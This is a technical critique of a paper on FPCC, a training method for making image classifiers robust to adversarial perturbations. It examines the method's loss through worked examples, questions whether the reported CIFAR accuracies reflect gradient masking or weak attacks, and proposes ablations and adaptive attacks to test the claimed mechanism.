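Suppose a picture of a dog produces the latent feature $u = (0.5, 1.5, 1, 1)$ at the layer with CFS. The next layer has PRO, and it computes

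$$x = (u_1 + u_2,\; u_3,\; u_3 - u_4,\; u_4).$$

Suppose also that the class pattern for "dog" is (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). The loss depends on which channel CFS removes:

| Channel removed | Next layer's latent feature | Feature pattern | Distance from "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0, 1) | (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) | 0 |
| First | (1.5, 1, 0, 1) | (1.15, 0.23, −1.61, 0.23) | 0.92 |
| Second | (0.5, 1, 0, 1) | (−0.30, 0.90, −1.51, 0.90) | 3.62 |
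| Fourth | (2, 1, 1, 0) | (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) | 2.83 |

If CFS removes the first channel, the cross-entropy is 0.57 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, this picture adds 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.66 to the total loss.

Training can lower the distance by changing the weights between the two layers. For instance, each unit of activity in any of the four channels could add (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0.25) to the next layer. The four channels sum to 4, so the next layer still gets (2, 1, 0, 1). Without the second channel, the sum is 2.5 and the next layer gets (1.25, 0.625, 0, 0.625), which has the same pattern. CFS and PRO therefore encourage each channel that responds to dogs to pass on the whole dog pattern, so that losing one channel weakens the response without distorting it.

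This redundancy is the most plausible way FPCC could make a network more robust, because an attacker would have to weaken many channels to disrupt the pattern. But a small change to the image can affect many channels at once, and the loss doesn't directly limit how much those channels change.

### How the class patterns move

Gradient descent also moves the class pattern towards the image's pattern. Because the distance is L1, each step changes every entry by the same amount, however large the gap between the two patterns at that entry. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the first channel removed, this image alone would change the class pattern from (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0) to about (1.40, 0.01, −1.42, 0.01).

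If the features stay still, each entry of the class pattern settles over many images near the median value for its class. Suppose five dogs have the values 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and −1.0 in one entry of their patterns. The total distance is smallest when the class pattern has the median, 1.3, in that entry, while the mean is 0.88. A few unusual dogs therefore have little influence on the target. The class pattern may also be one that no image could produce, since PRO doesn't force its entries to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

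PRO has no term that pushes the patterns of different classes apart. Mustafa and colleagues included such a term in their loss, but FPCC relies on the cross-entropy to keep the classes distinguishable.

### What remains after training

When the trained network classifies new images, Hu and colleagues add no noise, keep all the channels and don't compute any patterns or need the class patterns. The network has the same layers as it would without FPCC, so classifying an image takes no more computation. Purification does take more, because a second network has to clean every image before the classifier can label it.

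Training also needs little extra computation, unlike adversarial training. Generating random numbers and calculating averages and z-scores takes far less computation than a pass through the network. A layer with 512 channels and ten classes needs only 5,120 additional parameters.

Because the trained network has no random step, an attacker doesn't need to average gradients over many runs. The network also can't check or correct a new image's feature pattern, so any protection has to come from its weights.

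### Random noise and adversarial training

Both SFM and adversarial training change the image within a budget before the network processes it. Adversarial training searches for the change that raises the loss most, while SFM picks one at random. Hu and colleagues consider the random choice an advantage because a network trained on one kind of attack can overfit to it, whereas random noise is not tailored to any particular attack.

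But random noise is a very mild test because its effects mostly cancel out, as they did in the linear classifier with 3,072 weights. A network can therefore keep its patterns almost unchanged under noise and still lose them under attack.

In early layers, PRO measures even less of the noise, because it first averages each channel over its positions. If the noise were independent at the 1,024 positions of a 32 by 32 channel, averaging would shrink it to 1/32 of its size. The full, unaveraged grids still carry the noise to later layers, so it may affect the patterns there more.

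Random channel removal is also milder than an attack in one respect. Suppose five channels are critical for recognising a dog, and CFS removes each channel with a probability of 20%. All five are removed together in only one of every 3,125 draws on average, but an attacker would target those five. Random removal is harsher in another respect, because CFS removes a channel completely, while an attack may only weaken it.

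### CFS and dropout

Like CFS, dropout sets random channels to zero during training, but it also scales up the remaining channels, which CFS does not. If dropout keeps 80% of the channels, it multiplies them by 1/0.8 = 1.25 so that the next layer's average input is the same in training and at inference.

Hu and colleagues consider this difference crucial, and replacing CFS with dropout removed nearly all the robustness in their experiments. They explain that dropout makes PRO constrain enlarged features instead of the original ones. But the z-score cancels any factor that all channels share. In the four-channel example, dropout with a removal probability of 25% would multiply the surviving channels by 4/3. Without the first channel, the next layer's latent feature would be (2, 1.33, 0, 1.33) instead of (1.5, 1, 0, 1), and both have the same pattern.

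The cancellation is exact only if the layers in between have no biases. If the next layer added 1 to its first channel, the two versions would become (3, 1.33, 0, 1.33) and (2.5, 1, 0, 1), and their patterns would differ by 0.25. This difference is still small, so the explanation seems incomplete.

A larger difference from dropout may arise at inference, because CFS lacks the rescaling that keeps a layer's average input the same with and without the mask. If CFS keeps 80% of the channels during training, the average input to the next layer grows by a factor of 1.25 when the mask is removed. Across ten such layers without biases or normalisation, the factors multiply to 9.3. Logits of 3 for "dog" and 2 for "cat" would then become about 28 and 19, which makes the cross-entropy almost flat around the image and leaves PGD little gradient to follow.

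Some of FPCC's apparent advantage over dropout could therefore be gradient masking. This effect arises only if the logits in training come from the masked features, as the paper seems to imply, and its size would depend on biases and normalisation. Hu and colleagues report that the average input gradient doesn't vanish, but a few images with large gradients could keep the average up even if many have almost none. An attack using the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, would be a better check.

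### PRO and centre loss

A centre loss pulls features towards a central point for their class, so that images of the same class lie close together. Unlike PRO, it acts on the features themselves, including their overall size. If the centre for "dog" is (2, 1, 0, 1), an image with the latent feature (4, 2, 0, 2) is at a Euclidean distance of 2.45 from it, while its distance under PRO is 0.

A network can reduce a centre loss by shrinking all its features and centres and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. PRO improves on the centre loss by blocking this shortcut.

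Hu and colleagues also argue that having the right pattern agrees with how a network makes its predictions, while being close to a centre may not. The argument holds at the last layer, where only the order of the logits matters. It is much less convincing at earlier layers, because later layers may use the mean and scale that PRO discards.

### Ambiguities in the published method

The name "Spatial-wise Feature Modification" (SFM) is misleading. SFM modifies pixels, which changes the features only indirectly. It is spatial only in that each pixel gets its own noise, and the patterns that PRO compares contain no positions.

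The meaning of $\gamma$, which controls CFS, is also unclear. The paper draws each $b_d$ from a Bernoulli distribution with probability $\gamma$, which normally means that $\gamma$ is the chance of keeping a channel. But according to a later figure caption, a larger $\gamma$ keeps fewer channels. The paper's dropout formula supports the caption, since it multiplies the surviving features by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which preserves the average only if $1-\gamma$ is the share of channels kept. So $\gamma$ is most likely the probability of removing a channel. Setting it to 0.2 would then keep 80% of the channels, rather than the 20% implied by the Bernoulli definition.

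A program that used the printed standard deviation formula, with its missing square, would divide only by the tiny constant in the denominator, so the result would keep the scale that the z-score should remove. Rounding errors could also make the sum of the deviations slightly negative, and the square root would then fail.

Hu and colleagues say that the selected features go through $n$ layers of "linear operations" before PRO measures them. But networks such as VGG-16 set negative values to zero between convolutions, which is not a linear operation. The paper doesn't make clear whether PRO measures the features before or after that step. In the four-channel example, this would matter if CFS removed the third channel, because $u_3 - u_4$ would then be −1.

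The paper leaves the placement of the CFS and PRO pairs to a supplement, gives no values for $\lambda$, $n$ or the SFM noise budget, and links to no code. These settings could affect the method a great deal, because the L1 distance adds up over channels. If every entry of a pattern is off by 0.5, a layer with 64 channels adds 32 to the loss and a layer with 512 channels adds 256, before multiplication by $\lambda$. The same $\lambda$ thus gives wide layers much more influence than narrow ones. Unless $\lambda$ is small, the pattern loss could also outweigh the cross-entropy, which was only 0.57 for the dog.

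### Can the loss fall without making the features more stable?

A network could lower the PRO loss by adding one huge, constant activation, which would shrink all the other differences in the pattern. Suppose a layer has 63 ordinary channels with a standard deviation of about 2, and a picture of a dog differs from a typical dog by 1 in each of them. The L1 distance is then 63 × 0.5, or about 32. If a 64th channel has the value 1,000 for every image, the distance falls to about 0.5. Later layers can still use the 63 ordinary channels to tell dogs from cats, but those channels are no more stable, so an attack can change them as easily as before.

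Fahradyan and colleagues found activations of this kind in a normally trained ResNet-18, so FPCC could plausibly produce them, though nobody has shown that it does. Penalties on large weights would discourage them, and normalisation layers might too.

A convolutional network could also bring the PRO loss at some layer close to zero for all images by giving every class the same pattern of channel averages there. Dogs and cats would then differ at that layer only in where each channel responds. The cross-entropy loss wouldn't prevent this, because later layers can classify by position. An attack could then change the label by moving features around.

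Researchers could detect both cases by comparing an image's distance from its own class pattern with its distance from the nearest other class pattern. Both distances would be small if there were one huge activation or a shared pattern. If an image is 0.5 from "dog" and 0.6 from "cat", a small shift in its pattern could bring it closer to "cat" than to "dog". The same comparison on attacked images would directly measure whether training had made the patterns stable, which the loss on noisy training images can't do.

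## What do the Feature Pattern Consistency Constraint experiments establish?

In their abstract, Hu and colleagues claim that FPCC lets latent features keep their correct patterns even when the image is adversarial. But no table or figure in the main paper measures the patterns of attacked images in a network trained with FPCC. Almost all of the evidence is accuracy under attack. To support the feature-pattern hypothesis, these results would have to show that FPCC makes networks robust, and other evidence would have to show that it does so by preserving the patterns.

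### Networks, rivals and attacks

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10 and two residual networks, WRN-28-10 and ResNet-50. Another comparison uses VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The experiments on FPCC's individual components use VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

Five of the rival methods are forms of adversarial training: plain PGD training, TRADES, adversarial weight perturbation, and two methods that the paper labels MARGIN (2020) and SCORE (2022). Three others are the clean-training constraints of Mustafa and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues. Hu and colleagues also combine the Mustafa and Pang constraints with adversarial training.

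The attacks include PGD and Auto-PGD under both norms, FGSM, iterated versions of FGSM, and two patch-wise attacks called PIM and PIM++. The budgets are the customary 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 unless the paper states otherwise. The main text doesn't give the number of steps or restarts for PGD or name the loss that Auto-PGD uses. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that robustness figures are particularly sensitive to such settings. Hu and colleagues call PGD and Auto-PGD "adaptive attacks", but neither is designed to defeat FPCC.

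### Results on CIFAR-10

These are the main accuracies for WRN-28-10, in percent:

| Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, ℓ∞ | FGSM | PIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.24 | 61.38 | 50.71 | 50.31 | 58.86 | 19.36 |
| TRADES | 84.60 | 57.82 | 50.71 | 50.30 | 59.57 | 25.58 |
| Weight perturbation | 84.09 | 63.59 | 57.68 | 57.35 | 62.92 | 31.23 |
| MARGIN | 85.80 | 65.91 | 62.34 | 62.10 | 67.10 | 38.46 |
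| SCORE | 87.84 | 67.04 | 63.75 | 63.40 | 68.82 | 38.26 |
| FPCC | 88.64 | 67.28 | 65.58 | 62.84 | 69.33 | 57.95 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 90.45 | 27.68 | 24.20 | 22.78 | 43.65 | 14.56 |
| Pang and colleagues | 92.70 | 29.02 | 25.12 | 24.97 | 44.70 | 16.68 |
| Li and colleagues | 91.20 | 29.64 | 26.60 | 24.32 | 42.13 | 15.03 |

FPCC is 1.8 points more accurate than SCORE under PGD with the ℓ∞ budget, but 0.6 points less accurate under Auto-PGD. Switching from PGD to Auto-PGD, the stronger attack, lowers FPCC's accuracy by 2.7 points and that of the five adversarially trained networks by at most 0.4. So PGD missed some adversarial examples in the FPCC network that Auto-PGD found, and an even stronger attack might find more. The same weakness doesn't appear on ResNet-50, where Auto-PGD lowers FPCC's accuracy by only 0.4 points. FPCC's accuracy there is 61.39% and SCORE's is 61.37%, a difference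 of two images in 10,000.

Under the stronger of the two attacks, FPCC roughly ties with the best competing method. A tie would still be remarkable, since FPCC doesn't generate any adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than SCORE's, but about six points lower than that of the same networks after normal training (94.54% for WRN-28-10 and 93.77% for ResNet-50).

The attacks that Hu and colleagues ran probably overstate the robustness of at least two rival clean-training constraints by more than 20 percentage points. Hu and colleagues measured about 25% accuracy for the constraint of Pang and colleagues under both PGD and Auto-PGD. Tramèr and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy, 24%, when their attack used the cross-entropy loss, but less than 0.5% when it used a different loss. For the constraint of Mustafa and colleagues, Hu and colleagues measured 22.78% under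 Auto-PGD, whereas Croce and Hein measured 0.28% for a network that Mustafa and colleagues had released. The network designs differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

The same attacks seem adequate for testing adversarially trained networks. Plain adversarial training scores 50.31% under them, close to the 48.87% that Liu and colleagues measured for WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack. But FPCC has far more in common with the constraints on which the attacks failed than with adversarial training.

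An older method, the *Bit Plane Feature Consistency Regularizer* (CVPR 2020), gives a rough idea of what training for feature consistency can achieve without adversarial examples. It trains for consistent features across an image's bit planes, the separate binary digits of its pixel values. Its code page reports 34.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 1,000 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training. FPCC's claimed lead over plain adversarial training is about 13 points, roughly the same size as the older method's deficit.

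### CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, FPCC has a clearer lead over the adversarially trained networks:

| Training of VGG-16 | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.05% | 30.28% | 23.76% |
| TRADES | 51.14% | 31.22% | 21.87% |
| Weight perturbation | 49.49% | 30.10% | 30.89% |
| MARGIN | 53.86% | 34.52% | 33.30% |
| SCORE | 51.39% | 34.22% | 32.00% |
| FPCC | 59.87% | 38.69% | 38.54% |

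This time Auto-PGD hardly affects FPCC's accuracy but lowers TRADES's by more than nine points. It is slightly less effective than PGD against the network trained with weight perturbation, so at least one of the attacks on that network was weaker than it could have been.

Hu and colleagues understate their gain in clean accuracy over SCORE. Their text gives it as 4.47 points, but their table gives 8.48. The gain under PGD is 4.47 points, so they seem to have read the wrong column.

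### Patch-wise attacks

FPCC's largest lead is under the patch-wise attacks, which spread their changes over small regions instead of treating each pixel separately. Under PIM++, WRN-28-10 has 59.01% accuracy with FPCC and at most 37.29% with any other method. On ResNet-50, FPCC has 52.29% accuracy under PIM and 54.52% under PIM++, while no other method exceeds 36.3% under either attack.

These figures are hard to interpret because PIM, a black-box attack, did far more damage to the rival methods than white-box PGD. It reduced the accuracy of plain adversarial training to 19.36%, compared with 50.71% under PGD. An attacker who knows less shouldn't do that much better with the same budget. The patch-wise attacks may have had a larger budget than 8/255, although the paper doesn't say so. This is more likely than the white-box attacks on all the rivals being very poor, because other researchers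 have attacked adversarially trained networks hard for years and still find accuracies in the forties.

If so, FPCC may make a network resistant to strong, coarse disturbances, which would be useful and is plausible for a network trained with noise and missing channels. That resistance would not be evidence of robustness to small changes. FPCC's lead could also depend on which network the attacker used to build the images, which the main text doesn't name. Images built on an adversarially trained network would probably transfer best to other adversarially trained networks, which would give FPCC an advantage.

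### How much do the numbers vary?

The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars, but one of its attacks happens to indicate how noisy the results are. EOT-PGD computes ten gradients at each step and follows their average. Hu and colleagues include it because their training is random. The trained FPCC network has no random step, so all ten gradients are the same and EOT-PGD should do about as well as PGD. It does for FPCC on WRN-28-10, where the results are 65.72% under EOT-PGD and 65.58% under PGD.

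For some other networks, accuracy under PGD and EOT-PGD differs by five or six points. When Hu and colleagues combined adversarial training with the constraint of Mustafa and colleagues, the ℓ2 accuracy of WRN-28-10 was 55.13% under PGD and 61.14% under EOT-PGD. With adversarial training and the constraint of Pang and colleagues, the ℓ2 accuracy of ResNet-50 was 57.84% under PGD and 52.81% under EOT-PGD. The two attacks are nearly identical unless the networks behave randomly at test time, so leads of one or two points in the main table mean very little.

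### Taking FPCC apart

Hu and colleagues trained eight versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to see what each part of FPCC contributes:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.21% | 0.00% |
| SFM only | 92.08% | 0.11% |
| CFS only | 91.38% | 17.62% |
| PRO only | 92.64% | 2.82% |
| SFM, CFS and PRO | 89.42% | 74.37% |
| FGSM examples instead of noise, with CFS and PRO | 82.21% | 46.17% |
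| Dropout instead of CFS, with SFM and PRO | 87.63% | 3.07% |
| Centre loss instead of PRO, with SFM and CFS | 90.68% | 21.79% |

The text says that none of the three parts improved robust accuracy on its own, but the table shows that CFS alone raised it from zero to 17.62%. CFS, which removes channels at random and places no constraint on patterns, was the only part to produce a sizeable gain by itself.

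Together, the three parts give 74.37%, while their separate gains add up to 20.55 points. Most of the effect must come from some combination, but the table includes no pairs, so it can't show which one. The last two rows give some evidence. With centre loss in place of PRO, accuracy is only 21.79%, so SFM and CFS probably don't achieve much without PRO, unless centre loss does harm. With dropout in place of CFS, accuracy is 3.07%, which suggests that SFM and PRO don't achieve much without CFS. The table has no similar evidence for noise, so CFS and PRO might reach 74% without any SFM.

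In the row with FGSM examples, accuracy under attack is 46.17%, 28 points lower than the 74.37% with random noise. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to adversarial perturbations. Mądry and colleagues also found that FGSM training is prone to this, but it is the weakest form of adversarial training, so the row doesn't show that noise beats adversarial training in general. Alternatively, training the network to classify attacked images correctly may remove some of the irregularities that make PGD less effective. In that case, 46.17% would be the more trustworthy figure, and part of the 74.37% would be an artefact of those irregularities.

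The dropout row is the strangest result. Dropout differs from CFS only in its rescaling, which the z-score largely cancels, so a 71-point gap between them is far larger than expected. Gradient masking from larger logits at test time could account for part of the gap.

### Which budget does 74.37% refer to?

VGG-16's accuracy of 74.37% is labelled as a result under an ℓ∞ attack in the table comparing white-box and black-box attacks, but under an ℓ2 attack in the ablation table. One of the labels is almost certainly wrong. The white-box accuracies for the other two networks match the ℓ∞ column of the main comparison, which favours ℓ∞ for VGG-16 too, but the captions of both figures on VGG-16 specify ℓ2. The error matters because the two attack budgets are far from equivalent.

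Both readings are surprising because VGG-16, the oldest of the three designs, is more robust with FPCC than WRN-28-10, by 8.8 points if the attack was ℓ∞ and by 7.1 points if it was ℓ2. If the attack was ℓ∞, VGG-16 would also surpass the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench in 2024, which is far larger and was adversarially trained. That network scored 73.71%, though against AutoAttack, which is a harder test. A result this surprising needs a much more severe test than the paper describes.

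### Depth and the share of channels kept

Hu and colleagues also varied where they placed the pairs of CFS and PRO in VGG-16. When they added pairs one by one from the shallow end, robust accuracy barely changed until about the seventh pair and then rose steadily. When they started from the deep end, it rose immediately but tended to fall as pairs reached the shallow layers. They conclude that the pairs work better in deep layers.

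The conclusion is reasonable, although number and depth change together in this experiment. Moving a single pair from layer to layer would separate their effects. The result also narrows the hypothesis, because if a correct pattern mattered equally at every layer, constraining the shallow layers should have helped, or at least done no harm. It didn't help, which agrees with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that probes predict the class much less reliably from early layers. A class may have no characteristic set of channel averages in those layers, in which case PRO pulls the features towards a target that suits few images.

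The other experiment varied the share of channels that CFS keeps. Robust accuracy peaked when CFS kept about 80% of them, though clean accuracy dropped slightly, and both fell sharply when it kept less than 50%. Keeping all the channels is the same as training with SFM and PRO alone, so the curve includes one of the pairs missing from the table. The text doesn't give the accuracy at that point, only the fact that it rises from there to the peak.

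Hu and colleagues explain the low starting point by saying that unmodified features already keep their correct patterns, which leaves PRO nothing to improve. This may be true for clean images, but attacks easily fool the network that produces these features. If the explanation is right, keeping correct patterns on clean images does not protect a network against attacks.

### Do the masking checks settle anything?

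Earlier defences owed their results to gradient masking, so Hu and colleagues run three checks for it. The FPCC networks pass all three, but a network with severe gradient masking could pass them too.

One check is whether FGSM succeeds less often than an iterative attack. FPCC passes on WRN-28-10, with 69.33% accuracy under FGSM and 65.58% under PGD. The constraint of Pang and colleagues also passes in the same table, with 44.70% and 25.12%, even though Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The paper gives no FGSM result for VGG-16, the network with the most surprising accuracy.

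Another check is that black-box attacks should do worse than white-box attacks:

| Network with FPCC | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.37% | 80.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.82% | 70.33% |
| WRN-28-10 | 65.58% | 71.98% |

The network of Mustafa and colleagues would have passed this check as well. Hu and colleagues also don't identify the source of the attacked images. Counting the images that the network classifies correctly under both attacks would have been more informative. If the black-box attack succeeded on even a few hundred images where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack was missing easy successes.

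The remaining check is for vanishing gradients. Hu and colleagues report the average ℓ2 norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the image:

| Training | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| FPCC | 0.97 | 1.56 | 1.77 |

The averages aren't zero, but the normally trained VGG-16 shows how little this proves. To a first approximation, a change $\delta$ with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5 raises the loss by no more than

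$$\|\delta\|_2\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2 = 0.5 \times 0.38 = 0.19,$$

if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For a wrong label, some other class must be at least as probable as the true one, so the true class can have a probability of at most one half and the loss must be at least $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose the network gives a dog picture a 95% probability of being a dog. The loss is 0.05, and an increase of 0.19 brings it to 0.24, which still corresponds to 79%. On this estimate, the typical picture is safe. In fact, PGD fools the network on every test image.

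The estimate is also too low if the attack was ℓ∞. For a gradient with an ℓ2 norm of 0.38 over 3,072 values, the estimated increase in loss is at most $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \times 0.38 \approx 0.66$, again below 0.69. The gradient at the clean image underestimates the increase because the gradient grows as the attack reduces the network's confidence in the true class.

A larger gradient also doesn't show whether a network is easier or harder to fool. FPCC makes the average gradient two to four times as large, which should make the networks more vulnerable by the same first-order reasoning. But lower confidence could explain the increase without any change in vulnerability. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is $(1-p_y)$ times the gradient of the margin, so for the same margin gradient, a network that gives the true class a probability of 80% has a loss gradient 20 times as large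 as one that gives it 99%.

Another, less favorable explanation is that the gradients vanish on the images the model classifies correctly. VGG-16 with FPCC misclassifies 10.58% of clean test images. If those images had an average gradient norm of 9.2 and all the others had a norm of zero, the overall average would be the reported 0.97, and PGD would have no gradient to follow on any correctly classified image. Nothing suggests that the real distribution is so extreme, but the average can't rule it out. The median over correctly classified images would be far more useful.

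The main text doesn't report accuracy at larger budgets, which would also be useful. WRN-28-10 with FPCC loses 21.4 points of its clean accuracy under the ℓ2 budget and only 1.7 more under the ℓ∞ budget. The same change of budget lowers accuracy by 10.7 points for plain adversarial training and 3.3 for SCORE. The two norms permit different changes, so this isn't a proper test of budget size, but the attack on FPCC deserves a closer look because it lowers accuracy so little further when allowed much more room.

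### What the paper leaves untested

The main text reports only Auto-PGD from AutoAttack, omitting FAB and Square Attack. It doesn't state whether Auto-PGD used the DLR loss, a choice that matters most when logits are large. AutoAttack was four years old when the paper appeared, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. Running it needn't take long, because a sample of images would be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* used 1,024 images per model, enough to measure an accuracy near 65% to within about three points.

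Hu and colleagues also report no attack aimed at the pattern loss, although attacks on internal features were well established by then. *LAFEAT*, a 2021 attack built to defeat a wide variety of defences, uses intermediate layers to speed up the search for adversarial examples.

Even a full AutoAttack run wouldn't replace an attack adapted to the defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-tested Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack succeeded on at most 52% of the images, while an adapted attack succeeded on more than 85%.

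The main text of the FPCC paper omits several of the method's settings, which adds to the uncertainty. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established method, masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight. FPCC might do the same, so a re-test would need the original settings.

Some of the missing tests may be in the paper's supplement, which also compares the method with purification methods, but the conference's page for the paper doesn't link to it. The original paper is the only evidence found so far for the claimed robustness. Searches of the web and preprint servers turned up no public implementation and no replication or re-test by other researchers, though a full citation index might list one.

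Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their work lacks theoretical backing and that recent purification methods achieve higher robust accuracy. The abstract's claim of surpassing state-of-the-art models therefore applies only to defences that do not change the image or the network at test time.

### Do kept patterns cause the robustness?

The robustness has to persist under a better attack before anyone looks for its cause. A simple first test is to divide all the logits of a trained FPCC network by 10 or 100 and run PGD again. This doesn't change the predicted label for any input, so a fall in the measured accuracy would mean that the original attack had missed adversarial examples.

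If substantial robustness remained, the next step would be to complete the ablation table. Including or omitting each of the three parts gives eight combinations. Hu and colleagues trained five of them, leaving out SFM with CFS, SFM with PRO, and CFS with PRO. Training each of the eight combinations five times, for 40 networks in total, would show how much PRO adds when SFM and CFS are already in place, and how much of the difference is due to chance.

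Resolving the dropout puzzle would require training another network. In each training step, one pass could apply CFS without rescaling and be used only for the pattern loss, while another could apply the same mask with dropout's rescaling and be used only for the cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues believe that PRO must receive the original features, so they should expect this network to perform about as well as FPCC. If its accuracy under PGD fell to around 3% instead, that would mean omitting the rescaling affects accuracy through the logits, most likely because of gradient masking.

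Other controls could change PRO's target. One network could use a single pattern for all ten classes, which would keep the pull towards a fixed target but remove the class information. Another could use a random, fixed pattern for each class. If the shared pattern worked as well as FPCC, class patterns wouldn't be the cause. If the random patterns worked as well, it would matter that each class has a stable pattern, but not which one.

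None of this shows what happens to the patterns under attack. For that, one could measure how much closer an attacked image's pattern is to its own class than to the nearest other class:

$$G_l(x') = \min_{k \neq y}\|p_l(x') - d_{k,l}\|_1 - \|p_l(x') - d_{y,l}\|_1,$$

where $p_l(x')$ is the image's feature pattern at layer $l$ and $d_{k,l}$ is the pattern of class $k$. In networks trained without PRO, the average pattern of each class's training images could serve as its class pattern. The hypothesis predicts that $G_l$ stays positive for images that withstand the attack and turns negative for those that don't, and that FPCC keeps it positive more often than SFM and CFS alone. It would help to record the channel averages as well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, argue on theoretical grounds that attacks always shift the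 distributions of feature statistics such as channel means. Some of that shift may be in the overall level and scale, which the pattern leaves out.

A positive result would still be a correlation. Two attacks on the finished network could separate the pattern from the label. One tries to change the label while holding the pattern in place:

$$\max_{x'}\; L(x', y) - c\sum_l \|p_l(x') - p_l(x)\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le 8/255.$$

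If an attack often produced wrong labels while $G_l$ stayed well above zero at every constrained layer, keeping the pattern would not be enough to keep the label. A second attack ignores the label and moves the pattern towards a wrong class. If it made $G_l$ negative and the network still gave the right answer, the network's robustness wouldn't depend on the pattern. If either attack failed, the result would be weaker evidence, because the search might have been poor. The attacks also need checking for false successes caused by exceeding the perturbation budget. The re-test of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method describes a bug in which each stage of an attack starts with a fresh budget, so that after three stages the changes could be as large as 24/255.

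The most direct test is to take an image that fools the FPCC network and restore the clean pattern at one layer, changing nothing else. Restoring it gradually would make the test more sensitive. With $p$ for the clean pattern and $p'$ for the attacked one, the experimenter inserts $(1-\alpha)\,p' + \alpha\,p$, increases $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and records where the correct label returns. Random changes to the pattern of the same L1 size would serve as a comparison. If a small step towards the clean pattern usually restored the label and random steps didn't, in a network that had already withstood a strong attack, that would be good reason to believe that the pattern has the effect Hu and colleagues attribute to it.
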